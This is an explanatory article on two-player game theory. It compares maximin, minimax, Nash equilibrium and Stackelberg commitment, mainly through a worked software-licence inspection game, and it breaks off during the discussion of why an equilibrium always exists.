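# Maximin, Nash and Stackelberg solutions in two-player games with unequal payoffs that both players know

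## What is a two-player game with known payoffs, and what does it mean to solve it?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its simplest case is the two-player game, in which two people, firms or governments each choose from a list of actions, and the pair of choices determines how well each of them fares. Solving the game means working out what the players should choose, or what they will choose if both are rational. Game theorists have three classic ways to do this. A player can pick the strategy with the best worst case (maximin). Both players can choose strategies that are best against each other (a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash). Or one player can commit to a strategy first, and the other can observe it and reply (a Stackelberg solution, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg). These methods can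 lead to different choices and payoffs in the same game.

The field grew up over about a century. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, begin its history with Antoine Cournot's study of two competing firms in 1838. Émile Borel suggested a formal theory of games in 1921, John von Neumann took it further in 1928, and in 1944 von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the book that made game theory a field in its own right. Nash's work on equilibrium followed in 1951. Maximin, Nash and Stackelberg solutions all belong to the non-cooperative branch of the theory, where the players cannot sign binding agreements with each other. (A Stackelberg leader does bind itself, but it does so alone, without the other player's consent.)

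### An inspection game

Turocy and von Stengel describe a company, the inspector, that sells a software licence to a buyer, the inspectee. The inspectee agrees to restrictions on the software's use but would profit from ignoring them. The inspector can check for violations, but checking costs money. The table lists the inspector's payoff first in each cell.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee cheats |
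|---|---|---|
| **Inspector does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Inspector inspects** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

If the buyer is honest and the company doesn't inspect, both get 0, and the other payoffs are measured against this outcome. If she cheats and the company doesn't inspect, she gets 10 and the company gets −10. If she is honest and the company inspects, she still gets 0, but the company gets −1 because of the cost of the inspection. If the company inspects and finds cheating, she gets −90 because of a heavy penalty, and the company gets −6. This is better for the company than undetected cheating because it can demand a penalty payment, but it would still much rather she had complied, since dealing with the violation is a nuisance.

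*Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, traces games like this one to the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s, and surveys later uses in auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance.

The *strategic form* of a game is a table that gives both players' payoffs for every pair of choices. Game theorists also call a game in this form a *bimatrix game* because the table combines two tables, one per player. Here the inspector's table *A* has the rows (0, −10) and (−1, −6), and the inspectee's table *B* has the rows (0, 10) and (0, −90).

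### What the numbers measure

A payoff is a number that expresses how a player ranks an outcome, for whatever reason, including fairness or kindness, so it should not be read as an amount of money. Bonanno (2015) illustrates this in the textbook *Game Theory* with the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they get $50,000 each. If one steals and the other splits, the one who steals gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, stealing wins her more when Steven splits and makes no difference when he steals. But if she likes the even split best of all, and would rather see Steven get the money than nobody, splitting is better for her whatever he does. The dollar amounts alone therefore don't determine which choice is better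 for her. Bonanno calls a table of outcomes without preferences a "game-frame", which becomes a game once each player's ranking of the outcomes is added.

A bare ranking is enough as long as nobody takes chances. Once choices or outcomes are random, the sizes of the numbers matter too, and Turocy and von Stengel explain how to read them. Suppose the inspectee finds cheating exactly as attractive as complying when the chance of detection is one in ten. Complying gives her 0 for certain, so cheating must also be worth 0 on average, and with a gain of 10 for getting away with it the loss from detection has to be 90:

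0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0.

If she were indifferent at odds of 1 to 20 instead, the right entry would be −200. The −90 therefore already includes her dislike of risk, her embarrassment and anything else she minds about getting caught, and it need not match any amount she is billed.

The units remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change that player's preferences. So we can't conclude from the table that the inspector dislikes a payoff of −10 as much as the inspectee likes a payoff of 10.

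### Strategies, expected payoffs and best responses

A *pure strategy* is a single definite choice, such as "inspect". A *mixed strategy* is a choice made at random with stated probabilities, such as "inspect with probability 0.2". If the row player chooses row *i* with probability *x*ᵢ and the column player chooses column *j* with probability *y*ⱼ, then the row player's *expected payoff* is the average of the entries in *A*, each weighted by the probability of its cell:

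Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *y*ⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ.

The column player's expected payoff is the same sum over the entries of *B*. If the company inspects with probability 0.2 and the buyer cheats with probability 0.5, the four cells, read row by row, have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The company's expected payoff is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−6) = −4.7, and the buyer's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = −5.

The inspectee could do better than that. If the inspection probability is 0.2, cheating for certain gives her an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10, while complying gives her 0. Complying is therefore her *best response*, meaning a strategy that gives her the highest expected payoff against this particular strategy of the inspector. If the inspection probability is 0.01, her best response is to cheat, which gives her 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−90) = 9. The company's best response also depends on what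 she does. It prefers to inspect if she cheats (−6 against −10) and not to inspect if she complies (0 against −1).

A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn. So it is a best response only if every pure strategy it uses with positive probability is also a best response; otherwise the player would gain by dropping the inferior ones. A player therefore always has at least one pure best response.

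Ties between best responses cause trouble in the theory. A game without accidental ties is called *generic*, or *non-degenerate*, meaning that no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of pure strategies it mixes. Almost all games are generic, in the sense that a tiny random change to the payoffs breaks any accidental tie. The inspection game is generic too. The inspectee's table has two zeros, but both are payoffs for complying, so they don't create a tie between her strategies.

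### Dominance

Sometimes a player can choose a strategy without considering what the opponent will do. A strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. It *weakly dominates* another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Splitting strictly dominates stealing for the fair-minded Sarah, but stealing only weakly dominates splitting for the selfish Sarah, because both give her the same payoff if Steven steals.

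Neither player in the inspection game has a dominated strategy, but a small change in the payoffs would produce one. If the company's payoff from inspecting a cheating buyer were −12 instead of −6, "do not inspect" would strictly dominate "inspect" (0 > −1 and −10 > −12). If that payoff stayed at −6 but the payoff from inspecting an honest buyer were 0 instead of −1, "inspect" would weakly dominate "do not inspect".

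### General-sum and asymmetric games

In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Two-player poker is zero-sum if both players care only about the money and not about risk. *Non-Cooperative Games*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that games whose payoffs always add up to some other constant behave the same way, because subtracting that constant from one player's payoffs makes them zero-sum. In a *general-sum* game, the payoffs are unrestricted.

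The payoffs in the four cells of the inspection game add up to 0, 0, −1 and −96, but these sums alone prove little because the units are arbitrary. A better test is whether the players ever agree that one outcome is better than another, which never happens in a zero-sum game. Here, both prefer an honest buyer and no inspection, at (0, 0), to an inspection that uncovers cheating, at (−6, −90), and no change of units can alter that. One outcome *Pareto dominates* another if it is at least as good for both players and better for at least one. The dominance is strict if the outcome is better for both, so (0, 0) strictly Pareto dominates (−6, −90). It also Pareto dominates (−1, 0), but not strictly, because an honest buyer gets 0 whether or not the company inspects her.

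Symmetry is a separate property. A game is *symmetric* if the players have the same strategies and swapping their choices would swap their payoffs. In *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (2013), the exact condition is that *B* is the transpose of *A*, meaning *A* with its rows turned into columns. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects can each stay silent or testify against the other. Both get 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both testify; if only one testifies, that one gets 3 and the other 0. Symmetry depends on the tables as a whole, so the game is symmetric even though one cell has the unequal payoffs (3, 0), because the mirror-image cell has (0, 3). Turocy and von Stengel change a single entry of this game, from 3 to 1 for one of the players, and get an asymmetric game between an internet provider who chooses the quality of its service and a customer who decides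 whether to buy. The inspection game is even less symmetric, because its players have different actions and a company's reasons for checking are unrelated to a buyer's reasons for cheating.

### What each player knows

The theory usually assumes that the payoff table is *common knowledge*, meaning that both players know the whole table, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This is stronger than *mutual knowledge*, which requires only that both players know it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann defined it independently in 1976.

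The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example in which the extra layers of knowledge change what people do. Several friends eat barbecued ribs, and two of them get sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face, but everyone can see at least one messy face, so they all know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on their face, and says that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped it off. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then thinks, "If the other messy person had seen only clean faces, she would have wiped her face at the first ring. She didn't, so she must have seen a messy face, and it can only be mine." Both of them wipe their faces at the second ring. Everyone already knew what the cook announced, but before the announcement neither messy diner could be sure that the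 other knew it.

The same gap can occur in the inspection game. If the company knows that detection would cost the buyer 90 but believes that she has never read the penalty clause, it will still expect her to cheat, because it does not know that she knows her payoffs. If the two go through the contract together, the penalty becomes common knowledge and the company can reason about her choice from the payoff table. Games in which the players lack such knowledge are games of *incomplete information*. Auctions are typical, since each bidder knows only what the object is worth to himself. John Harsanyi founded the theory of these games in 1967 and 1968, and it requires much more than a single payoff table.

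Knowing the other player's payoffs is different from seeing the other player's move. A company that keeps its inspection plans secret and one that publishes its inspection rate can face the same payoff table, which both sides know. Conversely, a buyer may read the published rate while the company does not know what cheating is worth to her. In the strategic form, the players choose "simultaneously", which means only that neither sees the other's choice before making their own, even if one decides a week earlier.

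Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses the term "time and information structure" for who moves when and what each player knows at that point. This structure can change while the payoffs stay the same. For example, von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, turns a strategic-form game into a leadership game by declaring one player the leader and the other the follower. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy, and the follower then sees the probabilities but not the result of the draw. A buyer, for instance, might learn that the company audits one customer in fifty without learning whether it will audit her.

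### Three ways to solve the same table

A *solution concept* is a rule that picks out, for every game of a given kind, the strategies that count as its solution. Turocy and von Stengel use such rules to predict how rational players will play and to advise a player who faces rational opponents. There is some dispute about whether commitment is a solution concept. Conitzer's impression is that most game theorists would regard a game in which one player commits to a pure strategy as a different game, to which they would apply the usual methods. Conitzer agrees, but argues that commitment to mixed strategies is still worth studying as a solution of the original game, partly because it generalises the maximin strategies of zero-sum games as naturally as Nash equilibrium does.

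*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) traces all three concepts to the early work of Borel and von Neumann on zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who pursues their own interest necessarily harms the other player, so preparing for the worst is the same as preparing for a rational opponent. In a general-sum game the two can differ. An inspectee who wanted only to hurt the company would cheat even if inspection were certain, and would lose 90 by doing so, but her payoffs give us no reason to think that is her aim.

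The concepts also differ in what a player must know. A cautious player can work out a maximin strategy from their own table alone. A Stackelberg leader needs the follower's table to predict the follower's reply, whereas the follower only has to see the commitment and choose what is best for itself. For Nash equilibrium, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) observe in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that if rational players already know each other's choices, each needs to know only their own payoffs for those choices to form an equilibrium. They also prove that when two players are uncertain about each other's choices, their expectations form a Nash equilibrium if both know the two payoff tables, know that the other is rational, and know what the other expects. This result requires only mutual knowledge, so common knowledge of the payoffs is a stronger assumption than Nash equilibrium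 strictly requires, though a convenient one. The Nash entry in the table below describes a player who has to work out the equilibrium in advance from the payoffs.

| Solution concept | Assumption about the opponent | Order of moves | Payoffs the player must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | None; the opponent may do anything, including the most damaging thing | Makes no difference, provided the opponent does not see the result of a random draw | Own |
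| Nash equilibrium | The opponent plays a best response to the player's own strategy | Simultaneous: neither sees the other's choice | Both players' |
| Stackelberg, as leader | The follower sees the commitment and plays a best response to it | Moves first and cannot go back on it | Both players' |
| Stackelberg, as follower | The leader keeps to the commitment | Moves second, after seeing the commitment | Own |

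## What can a player guarantee whatever the opponent does?

A company that cannot predict what its customer will do can still work out the worst result of each of its own choices. In the inspection game, the worst result of not inspecting is undetected cheating, with a payoff of −10 to the company. The worst result of inspecting is finding cheating, with a payoff of −6. A cautious company will therefore inspect, which guarantees it at least −6.

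### Maximin strategies and security levels

A *maximin strategy* is a strategy, pure or mixed, whose lowest expected payoff over everything the opponent might do is as high as possible. That payoff is the player's *security level*, written *v*. For the row player,

*v* = max over *x* of min over *y* of Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *y*ⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ.

The inner minimum finds the reply *y* that gives the row player her lowest payoff from a given strategy *x*, and the outer maximum picks the *x* for which that lowest payoff is highest. Only the opponent's pure strategies need checking, because a mixed reply gives the row player an average of what the pure replies give, and an average is never below its lowest entry. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, suggest imagining that the player moves first, announcing her probabilities as a Stackelberg leader would, and that the opponent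 then picks the reply that hurts her most.

To solve the inspection game, we have to allow for random inspections. If the company inspects with probability *p*, its expected payoff is −*p* against an honest buyer and −10(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = −10 + 4*p* against a cheating one. Cheating is worse for the company at every *p*, and the company's payoff against a cheating buyer is highest at *p* = 1. Its maximin strategy is therefore always to inspect, and its security level is −6. If the buyer cheats with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 10*q* without an inspection and −90*q* with one. Her worst case is −90*q*, which is highest at *q* = 0, so her maximin strategy is always to comply and her security level is 0.

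If both are cautious, the company inspects an honest buyer and the payoffs are (−1, 0). The company gets 5 more than its guarantee because the buyer did not choose the action that is worst for the company. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) stress this difference in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*: the payoff a maximin player receives, unlike the guarantee, depends on what the opponent does. The company would have got 0 instead of −1 by not inspecting the honest buyer, so this pair of cautious choices is not a Nash equilibrium.

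Both maximin strategies here are pure, but often a player can guarantee more by randomising. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, uses a game between Alfa, who chooses the row, and Beta, who chooses the column:

| | Beta: Left | Beta: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alfa: Top** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **Alfa: Bottom** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

Each row alone guarantees Alfa only 1. If he chooses between them with a fair coin, he expects 3 against either column. Favouring one row would raise his expected payoff against one column and lower it against the other, so 3 is his security level. If Beta plays Left with probability 1/4, she expects 4 against either row, and no other mixture guarantees her as much.

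Such a guarantee is an average taken before the draw. Alfa can still end up with 1 in a single play, and Aumann and Michael Maschler pointed out in 1972 that a cautious player may not want to follow the result of the draw. Suppose the row player's payoffs are (0, 2) in one row and (3, 1) in the other. Choosing between the rows with a fair coin guarantees 1.5 on average. If the coin lands on the row (0, 2), switching to the other row would guarantee 1 instead of 0. But if he always switches, he plays (3, 1) every time, and his guarantee falls from 1.5 to 1.

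### Minimax strategies

A *minimax strategy* holds the opponent's best attainable payoff as low as possible. The row player's minimax strategy is the *x* that achieves

min over *x* of max over *y* of Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *y*ⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ,

where *B* is the column player's table. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe this minimum as a measure of how far one player can punish the other without regard for their own payoff. It matters most in repeated games, where the threat of later punishment can keep a player in line.

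In a zero-sum game, lowering the opponent's payoff is the same as raising your own, so maximin and minimax strategies are identical. In a general-sum game they can differ. If the buyer cheats with probability *q*, the company gets −10*q* by not inspecting and −1 − 5*q* by inspecting. Both fall as *q* rises, so she hurts the company most by cheating every time. The company's best response is then to inspect, which gives it −6 and her −90. Her minimax strategy is therefore to cheat, while her maximin strategy is to comply.

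Every inspection probability from 0.1 to 1 is a minimax strategy for the company, because cheating then gives the buyer no more than the 0 she gets by complying, and the company can't push her below 0. Only inspecting with certainty is a maximin strategy. In Alfa and Beta's game, Beta has only one strategy of each kind. Her maximin strategy is to play Left a quarter of the time, and her minimax strategy, which limits Alfa to 3, is to play it half the time.

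### Von Neumann's minimax theorem

Alfa's security level of 3 is exactly the payoff to which Beta can hold him. One half of this is easy to see. Alfa's guarantee cannot be higher than Beta's limit, since he would then have to receive more than 3 and no more than 3 in the same game. It is less obvious that the guarantee can't be lower. With pure strategies only, it is: Alfa can guarantee just 1, and Beta can't stop him from getting 5, because he has a reply worth 5 to each column. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies always close this gap when both players have finitely many pure strategies:

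max over *x* of min over *y* of Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *y*ⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ = min over *y* of max over *x* of Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *y*ⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ.

This *minimax theorem* applies to any two-player game because its equation contains only one payoff table, though textbooks usually present it as a result about zero-sum games and call the common number the *value* of the game. Suppose we keep Alfa's payoffs and replace each of Beta's with the negative of his. In this artificial zero-sum game, Beta really does want to minimize his payoff. His maximin strategy is unchanged, because it never depended on Beta's payoffs, and the value of the artificial game is his security level in the real one. Doing the same with Beta's table gives a second zero-sum game, whose value is her security level. Every general-sum game therefore has two security levels, which need not be negatives of each other. Alfa's is 3 and Beta's is 4.

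The theorem also provides a way to check an answer. The company guarantees itself at least −6 by inspecting, and the buyer can hold it to at most −6 by cheating, so no inspection scheme can guarantee the company more. Likewise, the buyer guarantees herself at least 0 by complying, and the company can hold her to 0 by always inspecting, so she cannot guarantee more than 0.

### Computing a maximin strategy

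Trial and error is enough for a table with two rows. For larger tables, the standard method is a *linear program*, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. *Non-Cooperative Games* gives the program for the row player:

maximise *v* subject to

- Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ ≥ *v* for every column *j*,
- Σᵢ *x*ᵢ = 1,
- *x*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every row *i*.

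The first condition requires the strategy *x* to earn at least *v* against each of the opponent's pure strategies. Maximising *v* then gives the highest payoff that the player can guarantee. If *x*₁ is the probability of not inspecting and *x*₂ the probability of inspecting, the company needs −*x*₂ ≥ *v* against an honest buyer and −10*x*₁ − 6*x*₂ ≥ *v* against a cheating one. Since *x*₁ = 1 − *x*₂, the requirement for a cheating buyer becomes *v* ≤ −10 + 4*x*₂, so the best choice is *x*₂ = 1, which gives *v* = −6. The requirement for an honest buyer then holds strictly, since −1 > −6.

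Each linear program has a *dual*, and under mild conditions both have the same optimal value. The dual of this one is to minimise a number *w* subject to Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ ≤ *w* for every row *i*, where the *y*ⱼ are probabilities. This is the opponent's minimax problem, so the equality of the two optimal values proves von Neumann's theorem.

Computers solve these programs quickly. For a table with *m* rows and *n* columns, the program has *m* + 1 variables and *n* + 1 conditions, apart from the requirement that probabilities not be negative. As Conitzer recounts, Khachiyan proved in 1979 that any linear program can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size. If the running time grows exponentially, it soon exceeds the lifetime of the universe. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for computing a Nash equilibrium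 of a general-sum game.

### Several maximin strategies, and options the opponent will never use

A player who has several maximin strategies can pick any of them, because each guarantees the security level whatever the opponent does, including when the opponent also plays a maximin strategy. Game theorists call such strategies *interchangeable*. Nash equilibrium strategies need not be interchangeable. *Non-Cooperative Games* describes the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both get 0. Swerving guarantees 1 and no strategy guarantees more, so each driver's security level is 1. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each of them, one driver swerves and the other doesn't. If each driver plays his part in the equilibrium he prefers, neither swerves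 and both get 0, which is less than their security level.

A maximin strategy depends only on a player's own payoffs, so it ignores what the player knows about the opponent's. Suppose the buyer's payoff for undetected cheating were −10 instead of 10, perhaps because she would feel guilty. Complying would then strictly dominate cheating, and a company that knew her payoffs could stop inspecting and get 0. Its maximin strategy would still be to inspect every time, which would give it −1 when she complies.

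The opponent's list of options does matter. Each option adds a condition to the linear program, so a new one can never raise the guarantee, and it can lower it even if the opponent would be foolish to use it. Ismail illustrates this by adding a strategy called "trick" for both players in the game between Alfa and Beta, though adding it for Beta alone is enough. Suppose it gives her 0 and Alfa −1 whatever he does. Left gives her 1 or 13, so it strictly dominates the trick, but Alfa's security level still drops from 3 to −1.

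The new option can also change which strategy is safest. In a game that Shoham and Leyton-Brown use to explain dominance, the row player's payoffs are:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **M** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **D** | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The column player always gets 0 from R and 1 from L. Without R, the row player's best guarantee is 12/7, or about 1.71, from playing U with probability 4/7 and D with probability 3/7. Adding R lowers the guarantee to 1.5 and changes the maximin strategy to playing U, M and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The row player plays M only to guard against R, which a rational opponent would never choose. Nash equilibrium does not have this weakness, because adding a strictly dominated strategy does not change the set of equilibria.

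### Is it reasonable to prepare for the worst?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern described the maximin payoff in 1944 as what a player can secure even against an opponent "guided by the desire to inflict a loss". The main objection to maximin in general-sum games is that the known payoffs, which already reflect any spite, often show the opponent has no such desire. When harming the player would also greatly reduce the opponent's own payoff, the cautious player guards against something the opponent doesn't want to do. Ismail concludes that a maximin player treats every game as if it were zero-sum.

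The usual reply is that a maximin player need not believe that the opponent is hostile. Shoham and Leyton-Brown recommend the maximin strategy to a conservative player who wants to assume nothing about the other players, not even that they will act rationally in their own interests. If you know someone's payoffs, you know what they want, but not what they expect you to do or whether they will make a mistake.

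This reply works better in some games than in others. The company's worst case is a buyer who cheats while it inspects. A rational buyer with no malice may do that because she expects no inspection, in which case cheating is her best response. But the trick is never a best response for Beta, whatever she expects Alfa to do. If Alfa lets it reduce his guarantee to −1, he must doubt her rationality or her control over her own actions. If he doubts neither, he can delete the trick from the table before working out his maximin strategy, and his guarantee returns to 3.

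A less extreme way to be cautious is *minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A player's regret is the difference between what they got and what their best choice would have given them against the opponent's action. Under this rule, the player makes the largest possible regret as small as possible. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare it with maximin in a game where the row player gets 100 or 1 − ε in the top row and 2 or 1 in the bottom row, with ε a tiny positive number. The maximin strategy is the bottom row, which guarantees 1, but the player's regret is 98 if the opponent picks the first column. The largest possible regret from the top row is only ε, so a player using minimax regret chooses that row, as would most people who didn't think the opponent was trying to hurt them.

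Another approach is to be cautious only about probabilities that seem possible. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989 for a decision maker who considers a set of probability estimates and maximises the lowest expected payoff over that set. Ismail (2019), in *One for all, all for one*, notes that different sets justify different choices. If the company is sure that the chance of cheating is at most 0.1, its worst expected payoff is −1 without an inspection and −1.5 with one, so it shouldn't inspect. If the chance could be as high as 0.3, the worst expected payoffs are −3 without an inspection and −2.5 with one, so it should inspect. If it can't rule out any probability, this rule gives the ordinary maximin strategy.

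### Maximin equilibrium

Ismail's *maximin equilibrium* is an attempt to build the opponent's rationality into the worst case itself. Imagine that the players have agreed on a pair of strategies, openly or tacitly, but that nothing binds them to it. Each asks how badly things could go if they kept their word. A maximin player would consider everything that the other might do instead. Ismail's players consider only deviations that would raise the other's own payoff. Ismail (2019) sums up the rule that they expect each other to follow: "Do not harm yourself for the sake of harming others." The *value* of an agreement to a player is the lowest payoff that the player could get, either from the agreement itself or after a profitable deviation by the opponent. These are the values in the inspection game:

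| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector does not inspect** | −10, 0 | −10, −90 |
| **Inspector inspects** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

An agreement to comply without inspections is worth −10 to the company because the buyer would gain 10 by breaking it. An agreement to inspect and comply is worth −1 because she would only lose by cheating. An agreement is a maximin equilibrium if no other agreement's values Pareto dominate its own, or if neither player could raise their own value by changing only their own strategy. Among pure strategies, only "inspect" and "comply" qualifies, and the company's worst case under that agreement is −1 instead of −6. If the company can randomise, an agreement on fewer inspections replaces it, because the buyer gains nothing by cheating when the chance of inspection is one in ten.

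Ismail proves that every finite game has a maximin equilibrium in pure strategies, and that every Nash equilibrium is also a maximin equilibrium. One aim was to protect players from options like the trick. If Alfa tosses his coin and Beta plays Left a quarter of the time, she gets 4, and switching to the trick would give her 0. Ismail therefore argues that Alfa can still count on 3. This is true only if Beta's deviations are pure. Left gives her 7 against Alfa's coin, so she could gain by playing Left slightly more than 4/7 of the time and the trick otherwise. Ismail's definition for mixed strategies allows such deviations, and Alfa's worst case then falls to about 9/7, which is still much better than −1.

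Maximin equilibrium also demands less of the players than rationality usually does, because it can include a strictly dominated strategy. In an example from Ismail, the payoffs, with the row player's first, are (6, 8) and (0, 0) in the first row and (8, 6) and (1, 7) in the second. The second row strictly dominates the first, yet the first row and first column form a maximin equilibrium. The column player would lose by deviating, so the agreement is worth 6 to the row player. The row player would gain by switching rows, but the column player would still get 6, so the agreement is worth 6 to the column player too. No other agreement is worth at least 6 to both.

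## What will two players do if they choose at the same time and know each other's payoffs?

If both players in the inspection game are cautious, the company inspects a buyer who complies, and then wishes it had saved the cost of the inspection. John Nash looked for a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change after learning the other's.

### Nash equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. If *x* is the row player's strategy and *y* the column player's, then for every alternative *x*′ and *y*′,

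Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *y*ⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ ≥ Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*′ᵢ *y*ⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ and Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *y*ⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ ≥ Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *y*′ⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ.

A player's *Nash payoff* is their expected payoff in the equilibrium. To confirm that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, we only need to check that neither player can gain by switching to a pure strategy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both suspects to testify. If one testifies, the other gets 1 by testifying and 0 by staying silent. Both therefore get 1, although each would get 2 if both stayed silent. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so it can be worse for both players than another outcome. The definition also doesn't describe how the players arrive at their strategies.

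The inspection game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so any equilibrium must involve chance. If the company doesn't inspect, the buyer's best response is to cheat. If she cheats, the company's best response is to inspect. If it inspects, her best response is to comply, and if she complies, the company's best response is not to inspect.

### The indifference rule

As Li and Li note in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026), a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy it uses has the highest available expected payoff. A player who mixes in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent between the pure strategies in the mixture. This is the *indifference rule*. Each player's probabilities must make the other player indifferent between the pure strategies that the other uses, and no unused strategy may earn more.

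Let the company inspect with probability *p* and the buyer cheat with probability *q*. The company is indifferent if

−10*q* = −(1 − *q*) − 6*q*,

where the left side is its payoff from not inspecting and the right side its payoff from inspecting. The solution is *q* = 0.2. The buyer always gets 0 by complying, so she is indifferent if

0 = 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*,

which gives *p* = 0.1. In equilibrium, the company inspects one time in ten and the buyer cheats one time in five. The company's Nash payoff is −10 × 0.2 = −2, and the buyer's is 0. An honest buyer escapes inspection 72% of the time, a cheating buyer escapes it 18% of the time, the company inspects an honest buyer 8% of the time, and it catches a cheat 2% of the time.

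There is no other equilibrium. If *p* were below 0.1, the buyer would always cheat, and the company would want to inspect every time. If *p* were above 0.1, she would always comply, and the company would never want to inspect. So *p* must be 0.1, and the company is willing to use both strategies only if *q* is 0.2.

The company's Nash payoff of −2 is better than its security level of −6 but isn't guaranteed. If the company inspects one time in ten and the buyer cheats every time, the company's expected payoff is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−6) = −9.6.

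### Why a heavier penalty leaves cheating unchanged

The solutions of the two equations have a simple form. The buyer's probability of cheating is

*q* = 1 / (1 + 4),

where 1 is what the company loses by inspecting an honest buyer and 4 is what it gains by catching a cheat instead of missing one (−6 against −10). The company's probability of inspecting is

*p* = 10 / (10 + 90),

where 10 is what the buyer gains from undetected cheating and 90 is what she loses if the company catches her. Each player's probabilities therefore depend only on the other player's payoffs. Rasmusen (2005) finds the same thing in a game between a government that may give aid and a pauper who may look for work. The pauper works 20% of the time, and Rasmusen calls it "a bit strange" that this number comes from the government's payoffs.

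Suppose the loss from being caught rises from 90 to 190. The inspection probability falls to 10 / 200 = 0.05, half of what it was, while the buyer still cheats 20% of the time. Neither player's expected payoff changes. The company saves money on inspections, but undetected cheating rises from 18% to 19%, which cancels out the savings.

Suppose the company kept inspecting one time in ten. Cheating would now give the buyer an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 190 = −10, so she would never cheat, and the company would then have no reason to inspect. Her expected payoff from cheating returns to 0 only when the company inspects one time in twenty. Her rate of cheating stays the same, because it has to leave the company indifferent about inspecting and the new penalty doesn't change the company's payoffs.

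In this model, a larger penalty reduces cheating only if the company receives some of it. If the company's payoff from catching a cheat rose from −6 to −1, its gain from catching one would be 9 instead of 4, and the buyer would cheat with probability 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The company's Nash payoff would rise to −1.

Around 1990, the political scientist George Tsebelis used a game of this kind to argue that heavier penalties don't reduce crime, which started a long controversy. Some critics replied that this might not hold if the players met repeatedly or if there were more of them. The economist Roland Kirstein modelled doping tests in sport and found that heavier punishment doesn't make athletes more likely to comply, and that no punishment can deter doping completely. These results assume that the enforcer can't commit to an inspection rate in advance and that people follow the indifference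 rule, which laboratory subjects often fail to do.

### What does it mean to cheat with probability 0.2?

An indifferent player has no reason to mix in the equilibrium proportions. If the company inspects one time in ten, the buyer gets 0 on average whether she never cheats, always cheats or cheats one time in five. The equilibrium requires her to cheat one time in five only because the company would otherwise change its behaviour. Many people find this a weak explanation of why anyone would mix this way.

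It makes sense for the company to randomise its inspections, because if buyers could predict which of them it would inspect, the others would cheat. It is harder to believe that a buyer decides at random whether to break a contract, but the equilibrium doesn't require her to. The company may sell to thousands of buyers, of whom one in five always cheat and the rest never do. Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, treats an equilibrium as a *steady state* of this kind, and points out that it makes no difference whether a fraction of the population always chooses an action or every individual chooses it with that probability.

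The probabilities can also represent beliefs. On this reading, the buyer has already made up her mind, and 0.2 is how likely the company thinks she is to have decided to cheat. Aumann and Brandenburger's results about what players must know to be in equilibrium depend on this reading.

### Why there is always an equilibrium

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players can use mixed strategies. Shapiro's *Equilibrium in Non-Cooperative Games* follows one of Nash's proofs, which uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For example, by Brouwer's theorem, any continuous function from a square to itself leaves at least one point where it is. In one dimension, the theorem means that an unbroken curve drawn inside a square from the left side to the right side must meet the diagonal.

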